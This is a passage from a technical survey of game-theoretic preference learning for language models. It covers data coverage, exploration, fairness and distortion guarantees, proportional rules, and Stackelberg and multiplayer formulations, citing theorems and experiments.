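In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) identified the condition that does suffice, for games with several moves in which one player's gain is the other's loss. This condition, unilateral coverage, requires data on each player's equilibrium policy against every policy the other player could switch to. The data can leave out cases where both players depart from the equilibrium.

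Cui and Du show that this condition can't be weakened, using two games with two options per player. The first player's payoffs are:

| | Second player's option 1 | Second player's option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First player's option 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First player's option 2 | 0 in one game, 1 in the other | 0.75 |

At the equilibrium, both players choose option 1 if the uncertain payoff is 0 and option 2 if it is 1. Only this payoff is missing from the data, yet no method can guarantee a duality gap below 0.25 in both games. Unlike preference games, these games aren't symmetric, so Huang and colleagues needed their own construction.

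Cui and Du give a pessimistic algorithm that uses only the judgements in the dataset. Its duality gap shrinks as 1/√n under unilateral coverage.

In principle, the condition can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. In example B, response 1 is a Condorcet winner, so its results against responses 2 and 3 are enough to confirm the equilibrium, and no comparison between 2 and 3 is needed. With 100 responses and a Condorcet winner, 99 of the 4,950 pairs are enough. But a developer would have to know the winner already to collect only those pairs. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from mu, mu must include every challenger, so every pair eventually appears. The only advantage is that the required pairs are likely to appear sooner than the full set. If the winner makes up a tenth of mu and the rarest responses a thousandth each, the rarest pairs that include the winner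 have a probability of 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million for two of the rarest responses.

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a self-play version of their method under a weaker condition, again using only stored judgements. The data must cover at least one challenger well that does almost as well against the returned policy as the best challenger does. The data then don't have to cover every challenger, but a developer can't check the condition without knowing how strong the poorly covered ones are.

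Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, prove a similar result for the regularised equilibrium, but doubt that stored data for language models can meet its coverage condition. They cite a training run in which the trained policy made its responses, on average, more than exp(25) (about 70 billion) times as likely as the initial model did. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models.

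These figures suggest poor coverage, but learning from stored data may still work. The coefficient in Ye and colleagues' bound compares a preference model's errors on the pairs that matter with its errors on the data. If the model generalises well to unfamiliar responses, the coefficient can stay small even when the probability ratios are enormous.

### Asking judges during training

Ye and colleagues instead propose collecting new comparisons during training, which requires a judge in every round. In each round, their algorithm fits a preference model to all the judgements so far and solves the regularised game under that model to get a first policy. To explore, it then chooses a second policy whose results against the first are most uncertain, and the judge compares responses from the two. With enough rounds and large enough batches, the first policy from at least one round comes close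 to the regularised equilibrium. The proof assumes that the developer can solve each game exactly and find the most uncertain opponent, neither of which is feasible for a language model. In practice, Ye and colleagues approximate the second policy by sampling several responses from the first and keeping the winner of a tournament among them.

Sampling from the current policy can be enough if the preferences come from a reward. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study repeated DPO under the Bradley–Terry model, with a judge who labels a new batch in each round. If the batches are large enough, each round brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better and is more informative. The error then falls exponentially with the number of rounds. With only the initial policy's responses to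 learn from, the error can shrink no faster than 1 / √n.

In a preference game, the important competing responses may be ones that the current policy hardly ever gives. The regularised equilibrium can give such responses a high probability when tau is small. Suppose the better of two responses wins 90 per cent of comparisons, and the reference policy gives it once in 100 million draws. With tau = 0.02, the regularised equilibrium gives it 83 per cent of the time, but a learner that starts from the reference policy and samples only from itself would need about 50 million comparisons to produce it once.

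*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that the number of comparisons needed by INPO, which samples from its current policy, can grow exponentially with 1 / tau. In one game with tau = 0.01, if INPO uses fewer than about 900 million comparisons, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the duality gap stays above a fixed constant in every round.

The same paper introduced Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) in June 2026 to remove this exponential dependence. ENPO adds a term to INPO's regression that rewards the new policy for keeping its predecessor's recent responses likely, which makes the updates more stable. It also adds an exploring policy, chosen so that its responses would best reveal a disagreement between the current policy and some alternative that the comparisons so far haven't ruled out. These responses go into the next round's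 data. The bound on ENPO's total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, without the exponential factor, and ENPO needs neither a preference model nor an exact solution of each game.

But ENPO needs a great many judgements, because in every round the judge must compare each response collected so far with new samples from the current policy. By the hundredth round, this takes about a million judgements per round, so the judge would realistically have to be a model. The search for the explorer also requires too much computation for a language model, so the practical version approximates it.

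The practical version was more robust than INPO when applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the largest steps tested, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, reached 58 per cent, while INPO's fell to 30 per cent, below the original model's 35 per cent. INPO's best result was 54 per cent. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of exploration from that of the stabilising term. A reward model acted as the judge during training, so the experiment doesn't test cyclic preferences.

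### Preferences with fewer unknowns

Another way to need less data is to assume that preferences follow a simple pattern. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe each response y by d known features f_1(y), ..., f_d(y). The probability that y beats y' is then, for example, the logistic function of

sum over i and j of theta_ij × f_i(y) × f_j(y'), with theta_ij = −theta_ji.

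This model allows cycles. With two features, it can reproduce any preferences among three responses in which no probability is 0 or 1, including example A. With ten features, it has only 45 unknown numbers, however many responses there are. A comparison between two common responses can therefore help predict how a third would do, even if it has never appeared in the data.

Lee and colleagues assume that a judge gives one new judgement in each round and that the available responses vary enough in every feature. Their simplest algorithm solves the regularised game for the current estimate of theta and samples from the solution, without deliberate exploration. The bound on its total shortfall grows only as (log T)², multiplied by d⁴ / tau and a factor for how well the responses cover the features. It grows slowly because regularisation makes the shortfall at most proportional to the square of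 the error in theta. But the bound holds only if preferences follow the assumed pattern and the developer knows the relevant features. For a language model, the features would have to come from a neural network, and nothing guarantees that human preferences follow such a simple pattern in those features.

### Choosing among sampled responses

A developer can also approximate the equilibrium without changing the model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, September 2026) proposes a method called Best-of-Nash. For each prompt, it samples N responses from the reference policy, uses a preference model to compare every pair, solves the resulting game with a linear programme, and draws the answer from the solution. With N = 64, this takes 2,016 queries per prompt. This stage needs no human judge, but it does need a preference model that has already been trained.

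Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap is at most 3 × epsilon × C, provided N is at least 4 × C × log(2 / epsilon). Here epsilon is the preference model's error, measured as the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and true probabilities over pairs from the reference policy. C is universal coverage, the highest coverage coefficient of any policy when mu is the reference policy. It equals one over the probability of the rarest possible response.

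A lower bound proves that no method with the same information can do much better. In its construction, the reference policy gives each of K responses equal probability, so C = K. The preference model predicts that response 1 narrowly beats all the others, which tie among themselves. The model is wrong only about responses 1 and 2. Response 1 may in truth beat response 2 by more than predicted, or it may narrowly lose to it, and epsilon is the same in both cases. Any policy the method chooses has a duality gap of at least epsilon × C / (2√2) in one of the two cases. With 100 responses, an epsilon of less than half a percentage point can leave a gap of 1/6, because an error in one pair out of thousands hardly affects the average.

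Hosseini and colleagues contrast this with choosing responses by a reward model, where the best possible guarantee is proportional to the reward model's error times the square root of the target policy's coverage coefficient. A coefficient of 100 then multiplies the error by 10, while a universal coverage of 100 in the game multiplies it by 100. Universal coverage is also never lower than the coefficient of a single policy.

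For open-ended text, the upper bound is uninformative because C is extremely large and a duality gap can't exceed 1 anyway. Even with epsilon = 0.05, a sample of 64 meets the condition on N only if there are at most four possible responses. In practice, with 64 samples from a Llama 3 model, the method still raised the win rate against reference answers from 63 to 74 per cent on summarisation and from 24 to 49 per cent on UltraFeedback. Because the reference answers are fixed, these win rates don't show how the method would do against its strongest challenger. The method also can't choose a response that the reference policy doesn't produce.

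## Average welfare and minority preferences at the equilibrium

A policy can win comparisons without serving the people who made them. A comparison shows which response someone prefers but not how strongly, so a majority's slight preference can outweigh a minority's strong one. When judges disagree, a policy that suits most of them may never suit the rest. Researchers have studied both problems using different standards of fairness.

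### Average utility and distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well the trained policy serves the average user. In their model, each user has a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for every response, which nobody else observes. Each user compares responses according to their own Bradley–Terry model and prefers y to y' with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (u(y) − u(y')))).

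Beta sets how reliably users pick the response with higher utility, and it is the same for all users. With beta = 4.6, a user who compares a response of utility 1 with one of utility 0 picks the worse one 1 per cent of the time. The preference function P gives the probability that a user prefers one response to another, averaged over all users.

The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method returns, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the policy always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility. Distortion is a utilitarian measure, since it depends only on average utility and assumes that different people's utilities are comparable.

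Suppose 85 per cent of users get a utility of 0.1 from response 1 and 0 from response 2, and the other 15 per cent get 0 from response 1 and 1 from response 2. Response 2 has the higher average utility, 0.15 against 0.085. But with beta = 4.6, response 1 wins 52 per cent of comparisons, so the unpenalised equilibrium policy always gives response 1.

If the minority grows to 19 per cent, response 2 wins most comparisons, even though about four in five users prefer response 1. Users with a slight preference often pick the response they like less, while users with a strong preference rarely do. The noise in the judgements therefore carries some information about how strongly people feel.

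### Why the equilibrium loses at most a fixed factor

Consider a user whose utilities for two responses differ by d. Their probability of picking the better one exceeds one half by at most (beta/4) × d, because the logistic curve is steepest at zero. It also exceeds one half by at least c × d, where c = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta)) − 1/2, because the curve lies above the straight line between its values at d = 0 and d = 1. Since c is never larger than beta/4, both cases give the same inequality, whichever response the user prefers:

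probability that y beats y' − 1/2 ≤ (beta/4) × u(y) − c × u(y').

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so the inequality still holds after averaging over users and over responses. Now draw y from the equilibrium policy and y' from the policy with the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left-hand side is zero or more, and

best average utility / equilibrium's average utility ≤ (beta/4) / c = (beta/2) × (1 + exp(−beta)) / (1 − exp(−beta)).

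The bound is about beta/2 for large beta. It is 1.08 for beta = 1, 2.34 for beta = 4.6 and 5.0 for beta = 10. It doesn't depend on the number of responses, but it grows without limit as beta increases, because perfectly consistent judges reveal nothing about the strength of their preferences.

No method can guarantee less distortion from one comparison per user. The example shows why if it includes many more responses, each with the same utilities as response 1. If the minority makes up 18.7 per cent of users, either response is equally likely to win any comparison, so the data can't show which response the minority likes. Guessing gives an average utility of about 0.08, when 0.187 was possible. If each user makes several comparisons, a method could look for patterns in individual answers, but Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any method that never gives more than an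 equal share of the probability to a response that loses to all the others. The equilibrium and the Borda count both meet this condition.

The bound also holds with the KL penalty. When comparisons are scored without the penalty, the regularised equilibrium wins at least half of them against any policy no further from the reference than it is, so the same proof applies to the best of those policies. Halpern and colleagues note that this holds for any reference policy and any penalty weight. With a heavy penalty, however, the standard becomes easy to meet, because the equilibrium stays close to the reference and is measured only against policies at least as close. If it were identical to the reference, it would be measured only against itself.

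### Larger losses under reward-based training and DPO

In this analysis, DPO has the same distortion as the two-step method because, without a KL limit, both choose the response with the highest average win rate against mu. Neither compares the chosen response directly with the best one, so the proof has to use the inequality twice, once for each response against mu. The resulting upper bound on distortion is the square of the equilibrium's, or 5.5 for beta = 4.6. For large beta, Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion is at least about beta, twice the equilibrium's.

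A KL limit can make the loss much larger. Take beta = 4.6 and three responses with these utilities:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 per cent of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Suppose response 3 makes up 98 per cent of mu. Responses 1 and 2 are then compared almost entirely with response 3, and response 2 gets the higher reward because it beats response 3 slightly more often (5.9 per cent of the time, against 4.8 per cent for response 1). This does no harm if the policy can choose response 3. But suppose the reference policy gives response 3 almost no probability and splits the rest equally between the other two, and the KL limit is log 2. The policy can then move freely between responses 1 and 2 but can hardly reach response 3. Reward-based training chooses response 2, whose average utility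 is about a quarter of response 1's. The equilibrium favours response 1, which wins 68 per cent of its comparisons with response 2.

The worst-case distortion grows exponentially with beta. In a similar example with beta = 10 and a minority of 2 users in 10,000, the average utility is 500 times too low. If the two responses in each pair aren't drawn independently, distortion has no upper limit at any beta. Gölz and colleagues see a risk for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a single Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

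These are worst cases, and the exponential one arises only when mu differs greatly from the reference policy. In practice, the compared responses often come from the reference policy. For that case, Gölz and colleagues prove only the lower bound of about beta and leave the true figure open.

### Guarantees for particular groups

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that distortion measures aggregate loss, then turns to how the loss arises between participants or groups. The equilibrium's bound on average utility doesn't protect any particular group. In the example with an 85 per cent majority, the other 15 per cent get zero utility.

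Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance. They judge fairness by comparing each group's average utility with what the best single policy for that group would achieve. The trained model has access to each user's group memberships and can answer members of different groups differently. If two equally common types of user each like only one of two responses, and each type likes a different one, any single policy has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that can respond to a user's type can reach 1.

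If the groups don't overlap, the developer can solve a separate game for each. But a user may be both over 60 and a parent, and one answer has to serve both groups. Solving a game for every combination of K groups could mean 2^K games, each with little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one policy per group and answer each user with a weighted mixture of the policies for their groups. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the policies and weights of the user's groups. With enough data, no fixed policy wins much more than half its comparisons against the resulting mixture within any group. The inequality from the previous proof then gives every group the same bound of about beta/2.

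The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite response, and the KL limit lets the policy always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and to measure utility. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with an equilibrium for the whole population. Picking a coffee at random scored 1.12, so that group did worse with training on the whole population than with no training. The simulated judges in this test never made mistakes, and the theoretical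 bound is infinite in that case. With beta = 4, the figures were 1.09 and 1.27.

The method requires knowing people's groups in both training and use, which raises privacy questions that a single policy for everyone avoids. It also can't help a minority that nobody listed. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgement, after looking at some of the data.

### When the equilibrium gives more than one answer

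Policies can also be judged by standards other than average utility. In the earlier case where 51 per cent of judges prefer response 1 and 49 per cent prefer response 2, the unpenalised equilibrium always produces response 1. One could argue that a policy should sometimes produce response 2 for the second group, even if this doesn't raise the average.

The KL penalty makes the equilibrium less one-sided, by an amount that depends on tau and the reference policy. With a uniform reference policy, the regularised equilibrium gives response 1 about 52 per cent of the time for tau = 0.1, 73 per cent for tau = 0.01 and almost always for tau = 0.001. A value of tau that gives nearly proportional shares in one contest can fail to do so in another. If the judges split 90 to 10, the equilibrium policy with tau = 0.1 gives the majority's response 98 per cent of the time.

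Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy always outputs a Condorcet winner if there is one. Liu and colleagues prove that if there is none, and no two responses tie, the policy randomises over at least three responses.

They argue that mixing should be common when there are many responses. In their model, each judge builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. The probability of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as the number of responses n grows, falling roughly as 1/√n with three judges and nearly as fast as 1/n with many judges. They conclude that the equilibrium can preserve minority preferences without an added penalty.

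That conclusion depends heavily on the model. The weights must stay between fixed bounds, so as n grows, the chance that a judge ranks any particular response first tends to zero. The model therefore excludes prompts with one clearly correct answer among thousands of bad ones. In simulations with only three responses, Liu and colleagues find that about 6 per cent of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. In the other 94 per cent, there is a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium gives only that response.

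Mixing is also a weak standard of fairness, because it requires only that the policy give more than one response. The equilibrium mixes because of cycles in the majority preference, whatever the size of the minorities. If 51 per cent of judges share a favourite, that response is a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium always gives it and never gives the favourites of the other 49 per cent, however many responses are available.

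### Why no simple payoff reproduces the shares

A stricter standard is preference matching, under which the policy reproduces the proportions in which people favour each response. If the Bradley–Terry model holds with scores r, the target is

target(y) proportional to exp(r(y)),

so the ratio of two responses' probabilities equals the odds that one beats the other. For a split of 51 to 49, the target is (0.51, 0.49).

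Shi and colleagues, who characterised the payoffs that preserve the Condorcet and Smith properties, also asked whether any payoff would make this target the equilibrium. They considered only payoffs that a developer could learn from comparisons. The payoff for y against y' must be a smooth function f of the ratio target(y) / target(y'), and the payoff for a response against itself must be a constant C. Neither f nor C may depend on the target or on the number of responses, n, which is unknown and very large for a language model. They proved that no single payoff of this kind makes the target the unique equilibrium for every target that gives all responses positive probability.

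The proof starts from what uniqueness requires. If the target p is the only equilibrium and uses every response, it must earn the same amount against each response j:

C × p(j) + sum over i ≠ j of p(i) × f( p(i) / p(j) ) = the same value for every j.

Now pick two responses j and k, and move a little probability between two other responses. The sums for j and k must change by the same amount, whatever the probabilities are. This is possible only if the derivative of x × f(x) is constant, which means that

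f(x) = a + b / x

for some constants a and b. With this f, the sum for response j becomes a + (C + (n − 1) × b − a) × p(j). For the sum to be the same for every j, a must equal C + (n − 1) × b. If b isn't zero, the payoff depends on n, which the assumptions forbid. If b is zero, every payoff equals C and every policy is an equilibrium, so the target isn't unique.

The theorem does not rule out payoffs that depend on n. Under one suitable payoff, y earns −target(y') / target(y) against any other response y', and n − 1 against itself. This payoff is useless for a language model because n is unknown. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could work, and whether a KL penalty would help.

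Under Bradley–Terry preferences, a penalty for diverging from the reference policy can help the solution match the target. With log-odds as the payoff, the game reduces to ordinary reward maximisation, and its solution is exactly the target when tau = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. DPO gives the same policy at these settings. But a real reference policy is far from uniform, so the solution's probabilities are proportional to the target probabilities multiplied by those of the reference policy.

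Preference matching also isn't always desirable, because pairwise probabilities reflect mistakes as well as differences in values. If a tenth of judgements on a factual question favour a wrong answer, a policy that matches them gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time. Preference matching is easiest to justify for questions of opinion.

### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use pairwise comparisons to set the policy's probabilities directly, without a game. Under their fairness standard, population-proportional alignment, each response's probability should be at least alpha times the share of judges who rank it first. At alpha = 1, the probabilities equal these shares.

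They want a rule with three further properties. It should be monotonic, as DPO is, and its policy should favour a response that everyone prefers (Pareto efficiency). It should also limit manipulation, so that a group that misreports its preferences cannot make the policy choose its favourite response with certainty unless the group is the whole population. Without a penalty, neither reward maximisation nor the equilibrium is proportional for any positive alpha or limits manipulation in this way.

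Picking a random judge and giving that judge's favourite response meets all four conditions, but pairwise comparisons don't provide enough information to do this. Suppose half the judges rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3 and the other half rank them 3, 2, 1. Every comparison is then a tie. Every comparison would also be a tie if all six rankings were equally common, but response 2 would then be the favourite of a third of the judges instead of none.

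The comparisons do give an upper limit on each share. Judges who rank a response first prefer it to every rival, so their share can't exceed the response's lowest win rate against any single rival. Write u(y) for that lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues set

pi(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses)

and prove that this rule has all four properties, with alpha at least 1 divided by the sum in the denominator. The table compares it with the equilibrium, using the five voters behind example A.

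| | Split of 51 to 49 | Example A |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judges who rank each response first | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) |
| Unpenalised equilibrium | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| Proportional rule | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) |

The proportional rule is exact in both cases because the lowest win rates add up to 1, which leaves only one possible set of shares. It also does only slightly worse in pairwise comparisons here. In example A, the best opponent beats it 52 per cent of the time.

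Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an alpha above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of responses. With 100 responses, the guarantee is at most 2 per cent of a proportional share.

The rule also lacks two advantages of the equilibrium. It can't always choose a Condorcet winner, since any proportional rule must give some probability to the response the 49 per cent prefer. Copies of a response also distort it. If the data contain four equivalent wordings of response 2 in the 51 to 49 case, each has a lowest win rate of 0.49, and the probability of response 1 falls from 0.51 to 0.21. The equilibrium would still always give response 1. A language model can word one answer in many ways, so this is a serious weakness unless the developer first groups responses by meaning.

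The guarantee depends only on first choices, so it doesn't protect a compromise that everyone ranks second. To let developers trade proportionality for majority support, Kim and colleagues multiply u(y) by exp(k × u(y)) before rescaling. As k grows, the policy moves towards the response whose lowest pairwise win rate is highest, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

The first test of the rule used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With k = 0, the rule won 60 per cent of comparisons against a policy that picked films at random, compared with 78 per cent for reward maximisation and 77 per cent for the equilibrium. Its alpha was 0.49, compared with zero for both of the others.

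They also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on general instructions, for groups of users who preferred different styles of answer. Alpha was 0.50 with their rule and 0.38 with DPO, while the win rates against the original model were 84 and 85 per cent. When the groups differed in expertise instead, alpha was only 0.14 with their rule and 0.13 with DPO. GPT-4.1 made the comparisons and decided which group each response suited, so these results depend on how well it represents the users.

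## Other objectives: fixed opponents, leaders and followers, many players

Unlike the proportional rule, other proposals keep the game between policies but change who the opponent is, when it moves, or how a player values the result.

### Win rate against a fixed opponent

The simplest benchmark is the win rate against an opponent chosen in advance, such as the model before training. IPO trains a model towards the best reply to such an opponent, subject to a penalty. Zhang and Ranganath (2025, *Preference learning made easy*) prove that only this type of score meets two conditions.

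The first, preference-consistency, requires that when the prompt and both responses are fixed, the score is an increasing function h of the probability that the policy's response beats the opponent's. The second, prevalence-consistency, concerns mixtures. If a policy behaves like one policy 70 per cent of the time and like another 30 per cent, its score must be the average of their scores, weighted 70 to 30. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

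The proof is short. Every policy is a mixture of policies that always give one response, and the same goes for prompts and opponents. The second condition therefore breaks any score into cases where everything is fixed, and the first gives the value of each case. The result is

score(pi) = average over prompts, y from pi and y' from the opponent of h( P(y beats y') ).

When h(t) = t, this objective is the plain win rate. When h is the log-odds and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, it is the average reward minus a constant. Accuracy on stored pairs fails the second condition because it weights pairs by how often they appear in the data, not by how often the policy produces them.

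The duality gap also fails the second condition, which is the main reason to doubt that everyone should require it. In example A, "always response 1" and "always response 3" each have a gap of 0.20, but choosing between them with a coin toss has a gap of 0.10. Mixing makes a policy harder to beat, and a score that averages over mixtures cannot reflect this.

A high win rate against one opponent therefore doesn't imply a small gap. In example A, the policy that always gives response 1 wins 80 per cent of its comparisons with an opponent that always gives response 2, but has a gap of 0.20. The equilibrium policy has a gap of zero, although it wins only half of its comparisons with the same opponent. Choosing a stronger opponent doesn't solve the problem. Every policy in example A wins exactly half of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy, so a benchmark that used it as the opponent would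 rank them all equal.

### How DPO's loss can improve while the win rate falls

Developers often monitor DPO's loss during training, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. Zhang and Ranganath give an example with three responses and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Response 1 beats response 2 in 90 per cent of comparisons and response 3 in 93 per cent, and response 2 beats response 3 in 60 per cent. The starting model, which is also the reference policy, gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and tau is 1. Each comparison pairs a response from the policy under evaluation with one from the starting model.

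| | Policy | DPO loss | Win rate against the starting model | KL divergence from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint X | (0.60, 0.07, 0.33) | 0.59 | 0.693 | 0.87 |
| Checkpoint Y | (0.56, 0.43, 0.01) | 0.64 | 0.708 | 0.86 |

Checkpoint Y wins more often and stays closer to the starting model, but its loss is higher. The loss treats a policy as a set of predictions about judges' preferences. Checkpoint Y almost never gives response 3, the worst of the three, and under DPO's formula this amounts to predicting that response 2 beats response 3 in 97 per cent of comparisons. The true figure is 60 per cent, so the loss is high even though avoiding response 3 was right.

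The conflict disappears at the exact minimum, where all the predictions are correct, but real training stops before reaching it. Training on stored data makes the conflict worse, because a policy can lower its loss by ranking two recorded responses correctly while moving most of its probability to a bad response that the data don't contain.

Training only on the winning responses has a different limit. If both responses in each pair come from the current policy, this method multiplies the probability of each response by its average win rate. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the new policy's win rate against the old one is

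1/2 + 2 × (variance of the responses' average win rates).

In example A with a uniform start, this is 50.6 per cent. It cannot exceed two thirds, because the variance is at most 1/12 even when the better response always wins.

Optimising the win rate directly avoids both problems in theory. To test this, Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two datasets. A judge model supplied the preferences and later measured the win rates. They tried three choices of h, four penalty weights and three ways of estimating the preferences on each dataset, for a total of 72 settings. In 19 of them, the trained model lost to the starting model more often than it beat it. Using the judge's preferences directly in training, instead of estimating them, did not consistently improve the results. Only the training loss tracked the final win rate closely, which suggests that unsuccessful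 optimisation was the main cause of the poor results.

They recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate, running direct optimisation with several random seeds, and collecting more varied responses before training on winners. For research, they suggest better optimisation methods or losses that follow the win rate more closely. The advice on checkpoints is useful whether or not one accepts the theorem, provided the developer tests against more than one opponent.

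### A leader and a follower

A fixed opponent never reacts to the policy, whereas an opponent at the other extreme reads each response before answering it. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) calls the first player the leader and the second the follower, after the economist Stackelberg's model of firms that move in turn. The game is the same as in SRPO, except that the two players' KL penalties can have different weights. Choi and colleagues solved the SRPO game with a loss on stored comparisons, while Pásztor and colleagues collect new comparisons during training and are as interested in the follower as in the leader.

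Pásztor and colleagues give two reasons for moving in turn. The follower improves a response it can see, which is easier to learn than beating an unseen opponent whose policy keeps changing. The leader also has no reason to randomise, so without penalties there is always a solution in which it gives a single response. They regard this as an advantage where users need consistent answers. In a cycle like the one in example A, where three groups of voters each have a consistent ranking, the leader gives the favourite of the largest group. Responses 1 and 3 tie in example A because each is the favourite of two of the five voters.

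The follower is useful after training, when a single user rejects an answer and asks for another. Suppose three responses form a symmetric cycle and the user has one favourite. Two draws from the equilibrium policy include the favourite 56 per cent of the time, and three draws include it 70 per cent of the time. If a follower instead gives the best reply to the previous response each time, the first two responses include the favourite 67 per cent of the time, and the first three always do because they complete the cycle. The gain is larger in example A for the voter who likes response 2 best. Three draws from the equilibrium policy include response 2 49 per cent of the time, while the leader and follower always reach it by the third response.

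This advantage depends on the cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner, the follower's best reply to it is the same response, so a user in the minority can keep asking and never get anything else. The follower is trained on the population's preferences and has no information about the individual user. Even with a cycle, a developer could do as well by asking the model for three different answers.

In practice, one model plays both roles. As follower, it receives the leader's response with an instruction to improve it. Pásztor and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B this way, with larger update steps for the follower than for the leader. A preference model fitted to human ratings supplied the training comparisons and scored the results. The leader won 73 per cent of comparisons against the original model and tied with a model trained by Nash-MD. The follower's revisions won 80 per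 cent against the original model and 59 per cent against the Nash-MD model.

The last comparison isn't quite even because a revision requires a second generation, but the extra generation alone doesn't explain the gain. When the Nash-MD model revised its own answers under the same instruction, the revisions won only 49 per cent of comparisons with the originals. The trained follower also improved other models' answers. Its revisions of a reward-trained model's answers won 67 per cent of comparisons.

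The results were more mixed for a model with 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 35 for the leader and 45 for the follower, compared with 33 for a DPO model from the same starting point. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the starting model scored 67 per cent, the leader 72 and the follower 62. The follower's longer prompt may explain its lower score. As with SPO, the convergence guarantee covers only the average of the policies.

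### Many players

A developer may have several judges, several reward models and a series of earlier checkpoints, and a game with one opponent uses only one of them at a time. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that this makes training oscillate and narrows what the model explores. In their game, n players each draw a response, and a judge compares each response with all the others together:

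payoff of player i = average of P(y_i beats the group of other responses) − tau × KL(pi_i, reference).

The algorithm, however, uses average results against one opponent at a time. In each round, player i's new policy is proportional to

(geometric mean of the other players' policies at y) × exp( eta × average over j of P(y beats pi_j) ).

If all the players start from the same policy, they stay identical. The geometric mean is then the current policy, and the average is the ordinary win rate w_t(y), so the formula reduces to plain self-play. The average policy has the same guarantee as before. Adding players therefore changes neither the algorithm nor its target when all players share one judge and pairwise payoffs are averaged.

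The target changes if the judge picks one response from the whole group. Suppose three players face the five voters behind example A, and each player's payoff is the chance that a random voter picks their response, with ties split equally. An equilibrium in which all three use the same policy is about (0.31, 0.14, 0.56), not (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). But finding it requires data on choices from lists, because pairwise probabilities don't determine which of three responses a judge likes best. Wu and colleagues model such choices with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists. Like Bradley–Terry, it assumes that each response has a single score, which is the assumption the game was meant to avoid.

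In the practical version, the other players are earlier versions of the model. The training loss fits the difference

log( pi(winner) / pi(loser) ) − weighted sum over earlier policies of log( pi_j(winner) / pi_j(loser) )

to a target. DPO, IPO, SPPO and INPO are special cases. INPO counts as a three-player game because its loss contains both the current policy and the reference policy, although the judge compares only responses from the current policy. The earlier policies thus serve mainly as anchors that keep the model from moving too fast, much like a KL penalty with several references.

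Wu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B for three rounds with a reward model as the judge, and GPT-5-mini scored the results.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 | 45.0 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4 | 45.6 | 6.87 |
| INPO | 56.1 | 48.0 | 6.95 |
| Earlier versions as players | 57.3 | 52.3 | 7.03 |
| Three players, each with its own reward model | 56.0 to 59.6 | 50.3 to 51.2 | 7.07 to 7.52 |

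The largest gain over INPO is four points on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Wu and colleagues also stress that only this method scored above zero on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but its score of 3.3 per cent is one problem out of 30. Because a reward model was the judge, the experiment can't show that more players help with cyclic preferences.

The version with three reward models differs most from a two-player game, since each player optimises for a different reward model. It is also the only version without a guarantee that self-play approaches any equilibrium, because the payoffs no longer sum to a constant. Training leaves the developer with three models, and the game doesn't determine which to deploy.

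### Repeated revision as a Markov chain

The follower's rule can also define a target without a leader. In June 2026, *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proposed starting from any response and revising it again and again. If the current response is y, the next one is y' with probability proportional to

reference(y') × exp( P(y' beats y) / tau ).

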